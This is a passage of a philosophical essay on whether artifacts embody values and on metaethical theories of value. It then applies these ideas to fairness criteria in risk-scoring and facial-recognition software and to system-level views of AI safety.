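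We might instead use a theory of the good life to choose the affordances that count. Ferdman (2024), in *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, holds that the human good consists in exercising our innate capacities excellently, and that digital technology affords some actions and constrains others. We could then focus on the affordances that help or hinder those capacities. That would shorten the list, but only for people who accept the theory, and Klenk wanted his account to be compatible with any theory of value.

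After discussing the spoon, Klenk changes his answer about the rifle. He now says that empty space isn't a relevant circumstance, so the rifle there keeps its affordance but plausibly loses its value. This seems to misapply his own test, which is based on what an artifact affords normal people in normal circumstances. In those circumstances, the rifle in space would kill as easily as any other AK-47. It affords nothing only if we consider it where it is now. A customs officer deciding which objects to ban would have reason to consider what the rifle could do in normal hands, while someone listing the dangers to people on Earth could ignore it.

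### Whether the value is in the thing

Klenk argues that when we call a rifle bad for enabling killing, we are judging a property of the rifle, just as we can judge a person's readiness to help as well as particular acts of helping. This is a reply to defenders of neutrality, who might say that the badness lies in the killing and not in the rifle.

The objector may then say that the value comes from the context, since the rifle enables killing only where there are people and ammunition. Klenk answers that the rifle and its context are both necessary and that neither has priority. This is reasonable, since a brick's weight on the Moon also depends on the Moon's gravity but still belongs to the brick.

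He adds that the designed-for account faces the same objection, with intentions in place of context. The objection can only worry people who accept that account, but Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, thinks it should worry them, because if designers' intentions explain an artifact's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads. Pitt would agree, and would say much the same about context.

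### Temptation and cost

Klenk's test is about how likely people are to succeed at something if they try, not how likely they are to try, although artifacts can affect both. If a fifth of people try to do something and half of those succeed, a tenth of people do it. A design change could alter the fraction who try or the fraction of those who succeed.

Opt-in and opt-out pension schemes allow saving to almost the same degree, since a worker who wants a pension can have one under either. They differ in what happens to workers who do nothing. Tollon reports that participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37% after UK employers switched from opt-in to opt-out schemes.

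Tollon accepts Klenk's account but thinks it needs to allow for such effects. A glass of water affords drinking whether or not anyone is thirsty, but it attracts a thirsty person more. A path through a forest may be just a way out for one walker and the way home for another. Tollon calls an affordance *meaningful* if it connects with a person's concerns. He also proposes grading affordances by their *force*, or how strongly they invite or demand an action, given the psychological biases that people share.

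His example of force is less helpful. He says that an AK-47 is more demanding than a handgun because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, whereas a small handgun might be meant only for self-defence. This brings the designers' intentions back into the account. He also confuses how well a weapon kills with how much it tempts people to use it. Someone with a pistol in a coat pocket may be more tempted to use it during an argument than someone whose rifle is in a cupboard at home.

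Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains how technology affects people's choices without relying on biases alone. He treats an invention as something that lowers the cost of reaching a goal, where cost includes time and effort as well as money. He imagines Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. To give the example some numbers, suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local show is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. Broadway is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 after the round trip, so she sees the local show. If a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes, even though her tastes haven't changed and nobody has forced her.

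Morrow uses this model against his own version of the neutrality thesis, which holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. In one of his counterexamples, a large fishery is hard to empty by traditional methods but easy to empty with industrial equipment. Once enough boats take more than their share, a crew that holds back loses its catch and doesn't save the fish. People who only want to earn a living can then ruin the fishery for everyone, including themselves. In another example, television offers such easy entertainment that people give up activities that would have been better for them in the long run.

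One might object that the crews are greedy and the viewers lazy. Morrow replies that we shouldn't condemn people for such ordinary failings. Even if we should, he says, the failings are nearly universal, and blaming them would be like blaming the human body's sensitivity to poison for the effects of a poisonous insecticide.

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, thinks that a fisherman who knows he is contributing to the collapse deserves some blame. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the collapse happened when it did. The same fisherman, with the same preferences and knowledge, would have done much less damage with a rod.

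Danaher also points out that technology can lead people towards good actions, such as monitoring fishing quotas, by making them easier or cheaper. But it can also make things harder. Danaher and Sætra suggest in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* that if technology makes the truth harder to find online, people may settle for something easier to find, such as reassurance. The bench dividers similarly make it harder to sleep on the bench. This may be a better description than saying that the bench doesn't allow people to lie down, because it also covers dividers that a determined person could sleep around.

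However, Morrow's argument doesn't show that artifacts embody values, because it concerns the effects of inventions and who is to blame for them. By his definition, even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral, because their effects depended on vicious people. Pitt could accept everything Morrow says about fishing and still deny that the nets contain values. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, side with Pitt against a later essay by Morrow for a related reason. They argue that observing how technologies change behaviour can't prove that the technologies have intrinsic values. That is true, but an artifact could still embody values because of its relations to people.

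### Gains and losses compared with design intentions

The affordance account deals well with harms that nobody intended. To apply it to the Long Island overpasses, we need to know which journeys they made harder, and for whom, but not whether Shapiro told the truth about Moses. On this account, a dike and its exact copy also have the same values, whatever the contractor intended.

Klenk thinks the affordance account also explains how an artifact's values can change. If people's abilities or circumstances change, so does what the artifact affords them. But this doesn't cover every new use. A portable cassette player could play sermons before any preacher thought of recording one, so the preacher's idea didn't give the player a new affordance, but at most made an existing one more normal. Klenk leaves the full explanation to another paper, whereas Heyndels can already account for such cases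 by counting the purposes of later users.

Because the affordance account leaves out designers' intentions, it has more trouble distinguishing a bread knife from a dagger. Both afford killing, and bread knives are usually easier to get hold of. The account also gives designers no special credit or blame. Klenk says the intention and affordance accounts are compatible, and that artifacts might get values from both intentions and affordances. If so, two people who disagree about whether a bridge embodies racism may just be using "embodies" in different senses.

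The focus on abilities also makes it hard to account for artifacts that affect people without enabling them to do anything. A dike protects villagers while they sleep, and a factory chimney can give the neighbours asthma. Klenk allows affordances to involve things that happen as well as things that people do, so he could say that the dike affords staying dry. But if the chimney affords getting asthma in the same sense, then an affordance can be any effect that an artifact may have on people.

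## Whether value itself is a disposition to draw a response

To apply the affordance account to an artifact, we have to know whether there is reason to welcome what the artifact lets people do, but the account leaves open what determines this. One answer is that being valuable is itself a disposition, so a thing is valuable if suitable people, in suitable conditions, would respond to it with approval.

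The claim that value is itself a disposition to draw a response is easy to confuse with the more modest claim that an artifact's disposition can be what is valuable about it. A dike, for example, is disposed to hold back water, and this may well be the valuable thing about it. That disposition depends on clay and water, not on anyone's approval. The bolder claim is that the dike's *being valuable* consists in a disposition to make people approve of it. An engineer could accept the modest claim and think the bolder one absurd.

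### Mackie's two arguments

John McDowell developed one version of the bolder claim in reply to J. L. Mackie. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the thesis that there are no objective values, and he gives two main arguments for it.

Mackie's argument from relativity starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies. Disagreement alone proves little, since people have also disagreed about what causes disease, so Mackie asks what best explains it. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*, he says it is easier to believe that the codes "reflect ways of life" than that they are perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted. People in monogamous societies, for instance, probably approve of monogamy because they live that way rather than because their ancestors discovered that it was good.

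The argument is weaker where the codes differ because circumstances differ. A country below sea level may require higher dikes than a mountainous one because flooding would do more damage there, even though both accept the same principle about risk.

By 1977 Mackie put more weight on his argument from queerness. Objective values, he wrote, would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and we would need a special faculty to detect them. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, explains that Mackie found "objective to-be-pursuedness" strange. An objective value would be something in the world that gave people a reason to pursue it, so that anyone who recognised it would want to pursue it, barring weakness of will and the like. Mackie didn't think his opponents were committed to the sillier idea that values attract people who can't recognise them.

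Mackie's question is more basic than Pitt's questions about colour and weight. If an instrument had a needle that moved whenever it came near something unfair, Pitt would have the observation he asked for. Mackie would still want to know why the property that moves the needle gives the townspeople a reason to lower their dike, whatever they happen to want. Physicists could discover a new kind of particle and still not explain this.

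Mackie accepted that some evaluations are plainly true. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, points to Mackie's examples of grading apples and awarding prizes at sheepdog trials, where people have agreed on the standards. If the national building code allows one flood in a thousand years, the town's dike is safe by the code, and there is nothing strange about that.

But someone who doesn't care about a standard may have no reason to follow it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith discusses Philippa Foot's example of the etiquette rule that a letter written in the third person must be answered in the third person. Someone can know this rule and ignore it without being irrational. A villager can likewise agree that the dike satisfies the code and still ask why anyone should respect a code that leaves out the other bank. Mackie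 denied that there is an objective value to settle that question.

### Values and colours

*Values and Secondary Qualities* (McDowell 1985) agrees with Mackie that when we evaluate things, we seem to be responding to the world. McDowell thinks Mackie called this appearance an illusion only because he had a false picture of what values would have to be. Values might be more like colours, which philosophers traditionally call *secondary qualities*, than like shapes, which exist independently of human responses. On the account McDowell uses, to be red is to be disposed to look red to us in certain light, so a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red.

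In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) says that a thing has such a property by having some other property that causes us to respond in a characteristic way. The tomato's surface reflects light in a way that makes it look red to us, and being red is having some property with that effect. If value worked similarly, the dike would be valuable because its strength, or some other property, causes people to approve of it.

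But causing approval doesn't seem to be enough to make a thing valuable. The poem *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* (Millgram) points out that we can change a thing's colour by painting it, which puts a layer between the thing and the viewer. So if values were like colours, we should be able to change them by interfering with people's responses. Suppose muskrats have burrowed into the town's dike and the council hides the holes under fresh turf. Everyone who looks at the dike now approves of it, but it is no safer.

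A defender can say that these people don't know about the holes, so the conditions aren't suitable. But suppose the town gives the villagers a drug that stops them minding floods. They know exactly what the dike does to them and approve of it anyway. The defender will say that drugged people aren't suitable judges either, which is surely right, but it is hard to explain why without saying that they no longer respond to the floods as they should.

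McDowell anticipated this difficulty. He links values to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited". On this view, the dike is unfair if it merits resentment, even if a drug prevents the villagers from feeling any. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* adds that this changes how we explain a response. It contrasts explaining the response as simply elicited by a valuable thing with explaining it as an instance of things being as they rationally ought to be.

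Adding merit to the theory makes it more believable but a worse answer to Mackie. The comparison with colour was attractive because light and eyes explain how a tomato causes us to see red, but they don't explain how a dike *merits* resentment. Mackie could say that meriting pursuit is just having to-be-pursuedness, the property he found strange in the first place. López de Sa (2006) argues in *Values vs. secondary qualities* that on one interpretation McDowell's theory makes values real but doesn't answer Mackie, and on the other it answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt.

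McDowell replied that the people whose responses count must be able to recognise reasons. We have this ability by luck, but our eyes' ability to tell wavelengths apart is also a matter of luck, and we don't usually conclude from this that colours are unreal. This is a good answer to the worry that other creatures might be blind to values, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts, as Mackie did, that there are values to perceive.

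### What we would want to want

David Lewis tried to define value without mentioning merit. His contribution to the 1989 symposium, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), begins, "Roughly, values are what we are disposed to value." More exactly, something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) sets out how Lewis explains the terms "value", "ideal" and "we".

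Lewis holds that to *value* something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires to smoke but doesn't value smoking. On Lewis's view, a tired councillor who has no desire to think about the village across the river, but wishes they cared more, values the villagers' welfare.

Conditions are *ideal* when we are fully acquainted with the thing in imagination. To judge how the dike shares out the floods, the councillor would have to imagine vividly what it is like to live in the dry town and what it is like to clear mud out of a kitchen every ten years. Lewis could not say that ideal judges are fair-minded, because that would use a value to explain what values are.

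"We" refers to the people who share these dispositions, which could be everyone. In the extreme case, no two people share them, and anyone who talks about what is valuable speaks only for themselves.

The theory has a good answer to the argument from queerness, since it requires only people with desires and imaginations, whose existence Mackie accepted. It also helps with what Smith calls the moral problem. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, and people who make them normally have some motive to act on them. But motives involve desires, and beliefs are distinct from desires, so it is puzzling how a belief could give someone a motive. The puzzle is easier to solve if the belief is about what we would want in certain conditions. Lewis's version makes the connection between belief and motive fairly loose, since one can want to want something without wanting it.

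Lewis accepts that his theory is subjective in that it explains value by our attitudes. But the theory still allows us to be wrong about what is valuable. The townspeople, for example, may be wrong about what they would want to want after imagining life in the village.

Moore had attacked a similar definition in 1903. According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, Moore's unnamed target was Bertrand Russell, who had proposed the definition in 1897 to a secret society called the Apostles. Moore argued that if "good" meant "what we desire to desire", asking whether what we desire to desire is good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But the question isn't silly, so Moore concluded the definition was wrong.

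Pigden thinks this conclusion is hasty, because a correct definition can be hard to recognise. If correct definitions were always obvious, philosophers could never learn anything by defining their terms. The fact that the question seems open is therefore only some evidence against Lewis. Lewis wanted critics to supply a plausible example of something good that ideal people would not value, and Pigden takes one from science fiction. In it, human beings spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. It might be better for the universe if they died out, but even ideal human beings would probably go on wanting humanity to survive, and wouldn't wish to lose that desire.

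A supporter of Lewis could insist that our extinction would not be good if we would reject it after fully imagining it. But Pigden needs only the weaker point that someone who thinks it would be good isn't contradicting themselves. He thinks "yellow" is different because in learning that word we learn that yellow things normally look yellow to us, whereas learning "good" doesn't teach us that good things are the things that ideal human beings would want to want.

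### When groups disagree

Suppose the people on both banks imagine both lives as fully as they can, but the townspeople still want to put the town's safety first and the villagers still want the two banks to share the floods equally. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this the problem of nonconvergence: if being a value means being disposed to draw a response from us, what should we say when we don't all respond alike?

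Lewis can restrict "we" to people who respond alike. The mayor's "the dike is fair" is then about how the town responds, and the villager's "the dike is unfair" is about how the village responds. Both can be true, just as one person can truthfully say "I'm cold" while another says "I'm not". But the mayor and the villager are arguing about the same dike and whether the town owes compensation for it, so it is hard to believe that both are right.

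The problem may arise less often than it seems, because few real disputes occur under conditions close to Lewis's ideal. If the mayor has never thought about what it is like to be flooded, then on this theory the mayor has a reason to find out before concluding that the two banks have different values.

McDowell rejects the idea that there is one truth for the town and another for the village. He thinks one side may be right, even if the other has done nothing wrong in failing to see it. Being right doesn't guarantee being able to convince everybody. That seems true, but it gives the villagers no way to show that they are right.

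### Whether approval comes first

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask of dispositional theories whether we approve of good things because they are good, or whether they are good because we would approve of them.

If asked why they value the dike, the townspeople would talk about children who might otherwise drown, not about their own approval. Lewis can accept this. People laugh at a joke because of the punchline, but the joke may be funny only because it tends to make people laugh. Similarly, preventing drowning may be the townspeople's reason for approving, while their disposition to approve explains why preventing drowning counts as a value.

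Lewis has a harder time explaining what would be valuable if we were different. Suppose humans had evolved not to care about drowned neighbours, even after imagining the drowning in detail. It seems that the drowning would still be bad. Lewis can get this result by taking "we" to mean people as they actually are, so that we judge the indifferent people's world by our own standard. But they could judge our world by theirs, and conclude that our dikes are a waste of clay. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but he admits that "it comes too close for comfort".

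McDowell can say that the drowning merits a response that the indifferent people would fail to give. Most of us would want to say this too, but it again relies on a notion of merit that he has not explained in other terms.

### Reasons to favour a thing

If we need merit anyway, we might as well start with it. On the reasons account, a thing is valuable if there is reason to favour it, whether or not anyone is disposed to. The dike would be valuable because there is reason to maintain it, even if nobody would ever care enough to do so.

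The main difficulty, called the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*, is that there can be reasons to favour worthless things, such as a vase that someone has promised to hand over. Philosophers also imagine a demon who will destroy the world unless we admire him. We would have an excellent reason to admire him, but he would not be admirable.

Counting only reasons that come from the thing itself would exclude the promise, which is not part of the vase, but it may also exclude too much. The reason to maintain a dike comes partly from the people who live behind it, and they are not part of the dike.

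It may be better to ask whether the reason depends on what the thing is like. If we promise to protect a vase, we have reason to do so however ugly or cracked it is. The people behind the dike give us reason to maintain it only if it can keep water out. This test works for dikes, but it excludes the dead mother's wedding ring, which matters to her daughter because of whose it was. Anyone who thinks the ring is valuable for its own sake needs another test.

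The reasons account also doesn't answer Mackie by itself. He would ask what fact about the world could give the townspeople a reason to lower the dike if they don't want to. A supporter of Lewis could answer that reasons depend on what we would want to want, but then the reasons account would be a version of the dispositional theory, not a rival to it.

### What would make the claims about the dike true

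The table shows what each theory implies about the town's dike. Lewis defined what it is for something to be a value, but he didn't define "safe" or "unfair", so his row applies his definition to the standards those words involve.

| | "It is safe" is true if | "It is unfair" is true if |
|---|---|---|
| **McDowell** | the dike merits the town's confidence | what the dike does to the village merits resentment |
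| **Lewis** | the chance of a flood is within a limit that we would want to want, having fully imagined living with it | it shares out the floods in a way that we would want not to want, having fully imagined life on both banks |
| **Reasons account** | there is reason to rely on the dike, because of how it would hold | there is reason to object to the dike, because of how it floods the village |

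In every row, the town's actual confidence is irrelevant. Applying any of the three theories also requires the same engineering facts, so we can measure how often the village floods without first choosing between McDowell and Lewis.

The dike could be both safe for the town and unfair to the village. This fits Lewis's view that values are diverse and often conflict. But he offered no account of how to balance them, so the council can't decide whether to lower the dike from his definition alone.

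### If no value makes them true

An *error theorist* about morality thinks that moral claims are untrue because nothing has the properties they ascribe. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) attributes this view to Mackie, as is usual. On this view it isn't true that the dike is unfair, but that doesn't help the mayor, because it isn't true that the dike is morally acceptable either. Like Harman's argument, error theory applies to people's acts as well as to artifacts, so the council's decision to raise the dike would also not be unfair.

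An error theorist can still say that the dike has made floods in the village five times as frequent, that it may breach an agreement between the two banks, and that people who want the banks to share the floods equally therefore have reason to lower it.

Berker argues that Mackie himself was not an error theorist in this sense. By his count, Mackie says 46 times in the relevant chapter that there are no objective values, but never that there are no moral values. Berker concludes that Mackie thought moral values exist and depend on our concerns. He admits that some passages fit this reading less well, but the reading explains why Mackie spent much of the book defending views about right and wrong. For Mackie, morality is "not to be discovered but to be made". On this reading, we should ask which rules about sharing floods we want people to adopt, and the dike may be unfair by those rules.

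Smith points out that someone could also accept a dispositional definition and still be an error theorist. If "unfair" meant "disposed to draw disapproval from everyone in ideal conditions", and even then people would never all disapprove of the same thing, nothing would be unfair.

*Expressivists* think we shouldn't be looking for a property at all. Like Ayer, they hold that someone who calls the dike unfair is mainly expressing an attitude. This view has difficulty with sentences that use the word without expressing that attitude. A judge who says "if the dike is unfair, the town should pay" hasn't condemned the dike. In his programme of *quasi-realism*, Simon Blackburn tries to explain how moral sentences can work like descriptions in such cases, although they don't express beliefs.

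If it succeeds, an expressivist can say it is true that the dike is unfair, and that the dike would still be unfair if a drug made the villagers stop minding. The expressivist disapproves of the extra floods, which the drug would not prevent.

Expressivists can also use Hare's requirement that we judge like cases alike. A mayor who calls the dike fair must be prepared to call an identical dike on the other bank fair, even though it would send the floods to the town.

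## Fairness and safety as properties of AI systems

A computer program usually gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, which may make Hare's requirement that we judge like cases alike seem easy to check. But people who call a program unfair often mean that it treats one group worse than another. "Treating two groups alike" can mean several things, and often no program can do all of them at once.

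### Three fairness criteria

Suppose a tax office uses a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into classes, to pick out tax returns that probably contain a mistake. Everyone the program flags gets an audit. The office wants it to treat the eastern and western districts equally, which could mean:

- *Equal selection rates*: the program flags the same share of people in both districts.
- *Equal error rates*: it wrongly flags the same share of the people whose returns are correct, and it misses the same share of the people whose returns contain a mistake.
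- *Equal precision*: of the people it flags, the same share really have made a mistake.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls these statistical parity, error rate balance and predictive parity.

Each district has 1,000 taxpayers. In both, the program flags 80% of the returns that contain a mistake (its *true-positive rate*) and 20% of the returns that don't (its *false-positive rate*). The districts differ only in their *base rate*, the share of taxpayers who have made a mistake.

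| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| **People with a mistake (base rate)** | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| **Rightly flagged** | 80% of 500 = 400 | 80% of 200 = 160 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 20% of 500 = 100 | 20% of 800 = 160 |
| **All flagged (selection rate)** | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| **Precision** | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 320 = 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates and the precision are not. People in the west could complain that half of their audits are a waste of time, and people in the east could complain that they are audited more.

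Suppose a confusing new form raises the base rate in the west to 50%, and the program still flags 80% of the mistaken returns and 20% of the correct ones. The figures for the west then match those for the east, so the program meets all three criteria even though its code has not changed.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova connects these quantities with an identity, in which *p* is the base rate:

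false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

For the west, this gives (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. The identity is just a way of counting people. The base rate determines how many mistaken returns there are for each correct one, the true-positive rate determines what share of the mistaken returns the program flags, and the precision determines how many wrong flags there are for each right one.

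A group's false-positive rate depends only on its precision, true-positive rate and base rate. If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must therefore differ, except in extreme cases such as a program that never flags anyone wrongly.

The tax office could try to satisfy taxpayers in the west by raising the program's precision there to 80%. If the program still catches 160 mistaken returns, it will wrongly flag 40 of the 800 correct ones, or 5%. But the false-positive rate in the east is still 20%, so a careful taxpayer there is now four times as likely to get a pointless audit as one in the west.

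Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind, over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

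Both were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The identity implies that a program with equal precision and equal true-positive rates for both groups would have to wrongly flag black defendants about 1.6 times as often as white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended.

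Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. One of their conditions is *calibration*, which means that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% in each group reoffend. They also require that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. A program can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to a human judge.

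The threshold matters as well as the population. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and someone has to decide which scores count as "high risk". Chouldechova found roughly equal precision with the cutoff at 4 or above, but unequal error rates at every cutoff. The claim that COMPAS has equal precision is therefore incomplete without a population and a threshold, just as the claim that a dike will hold is incomplete without a sea level.

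### From equal numbers to fairness

A program can meet every criterion and still be a bad way to treat people. If both districts have a base rate of 50%, the tax office could replace its program with a coin toss for each taxpayer and meet all three criteria. The coin toss would flag half of each district, half of the careful people and half of the careless ones, and half of its flags would be right. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly point out that when base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all their conditions, but few people would think a court fair if it ignored all the evidence about a defendant.

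Much of a risk score's fairness also depends on how people use it. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", works out what happens if a high-risk score brings a longer sentence. Suppose low-risk defendants get one year and high-risk defendants get three, and the false-positive rates in two groups are 20% and 5%. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average sentence is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 years in the first group and 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1 years in the second, a difference of nearly four months. But if a high score brought drug treatment or help with finding work, the same error rates would give the first group more help, and the people with grounds for complaint would be those the program had missed.

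Measurements can also capture the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known program that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. The program used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. A test that compared predicted with actual costs might have revealed no problem. A measurement has *construct validity* if it captures what it is meant to capture. This is also in question for COMPAS, because the records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime.

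Even with perfect data, someone would have to choose between the criteria. Like the doctor who objected to numbered tickets, people who argue about COMPAS may agree about what the program does and still disagree about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one. The identity shows that they can't avoid this choice when base rates differ, but it doesn't show which criterion to choose.

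### A police face search

British police use facial recognition software on the Police National Database to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, they run about 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) audited the software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

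The laboratory measured how often the software offers a match for someone who is not in the database. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the results at one of the lower thresholds:

| Person in the picture | False matches per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|
| **White** | 4 |
| **Asian** | 400 |
| **Black** | 550 |
| **Black men only** | 40 |
| **Black women only** | 990 |

Chouldechova's identity doesn't plausibly explain a gap this large. With equal precision and equal true-positive rates, the odds that a person in a police picture is in the database would have to be more than a hundred times higher for black people than for white people. A more likely explanation is that the software is worse at telling some faces apart. The choice of groups also matters, since the last two rows show that an auditor who looked only at race would have missed how much of the problem fell on women.

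Raising the threshold, so that the software offers only closer matches, reduces the bias. Police chiefs raised it after learning about the problem in September 2024 but reversed the decision the following month, according to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, and police forces complained of losing leads. The documents as reported don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so we can't tell how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed.

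The threshold also mattered in an earlier test of a different system, which London's Metropolitan Police uses. Biometric Update reports that black people had significantly more false matches than Asian or white people only at the lower thresholds. In both cases it would be misleading to call the software biased or unbiased without giving the threshold. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police were using with the national database.

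A false match also doesn't automatically lead to a wrongful arrest. The Home Office says that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it, and by November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate later found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, not evidence. It also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. How much false matches harm innocent people depends on the officers as well as the software.

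### Safety and reliability

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the engineering discipline called *system safety*, holds that safety is a property of a whole system, which includes operators, managers and rules as well as equipment. In her view, we can find out whether a system is safe only by examining how its parts work together in their surroundings. *Reliability*, by contrast, can belong to a single component, because a component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires.

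A self-driving car illustrates the difference. Suppose the software always detects obstacles 30 metres ahead and the brakes always stop the car within 40 metres, as their specifications require. Both components are perfectly reliable, but the car can still hit an obstacle. Engineers could fix the problem by improving the software, improving the brakes, or making the car drive more slowly, so it would be arbitrary to call either component the unsafe one.

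Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses Leveson's work to argue that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He argues that flights can be safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because crews get new measurements during the flight and have trained for sudden changes. His example of reliability without safety is face recognition that works perfectly for people who want to persecute a minority. The car seems a better example, since one could call the persecution an evil use of the software rather than a failure of safety.

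System safety engineers call safety an *emergent* property. Kroll and colleagues explain that safety is much simpler to describe at the level of the whole system than component by component. They also warn against assuming that a component will be safe in a new system because it was safe in an old one. For example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner in ways pilots didn't know about, and after a series of fatal accidents the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

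### Applying system safety to AI

Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a few days earlier. The report defined an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe objects that this definition covers only the model's outputs and leaves out the people who read and act on them. The same wrong dosage might kill a patient in one hospital and do no harm in another where a pharmacist checks every prescription. He concludes that no model can be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can describe all the systems that a general-purpose model will end up in.

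Kroll and colleagues make a similar case against relying on test scores. The AUC in their title is the "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. They accept that good results on tests of fairness, safety or accuracy are necessary, but deny that such results can establish safety, because the tests cover only a component of a system. They want developers to also look for hazards such as constant rushing, managers who don't want bad news, and targets that staff can meet without reducing any risk.

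Participants in a 2025 workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation also agreed that safety depends on context. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills water in the home of a person who needs assistance. It also points out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of self-driving cars that all make the same mistake. The number of copies in use is therefore part of the context, even if the copies are identical.

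The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made an influential earlier version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They were mainly concerned with misuse. A phishing email, which is meant to trick someone into opening a harmful link, may look just like an ordinary email about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. So a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences, such as programs that scan incoming email, had to be outside the model.

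They allowed a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They had also listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether someone has consented. The correction fits their argument because it depends on information the model lacks.

However, the phishing example shows only that a capable model can't separate good uses from bad ones. It doesn't show that all models are equally dangerous when misused. A model that writes clumsy emails would be less useful to a criminal, and that difference would come from the model.

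### Hazards that travel with the model

A bottle of strong painkillers is a useful comparison. Whether a house with the bottle in it is safe for a small child depends on the cap, the shelf and the parents, so a chemist couldn't determine it by analysing the pills. But the pills are poisonous to small children in every house. Tipping them into a bowl removes the protection of the childproof cap but doesn't change how poisonous they are.

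Some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, stay with an AI model wherever someone runs it. The company that made the model may add filters and watch for suspicious requests, but those protections can disappear if someone steals the model. They also matter less if the company publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with suitable computers can then run it without the filters.

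The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and found a smaller gap in later tests. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made after February 2026. Still, a society that relies on one company's filters may need other defences when models of similar ability become available without those filters.

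Companies already treat some hazards as properties of a model. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. This definition describes what the model can do and leaves out who is using it. The hazard is still relational, because "well-defended" depends on the defences that people have built. If those defences improved enough, the same model would no longer reach the threshold.

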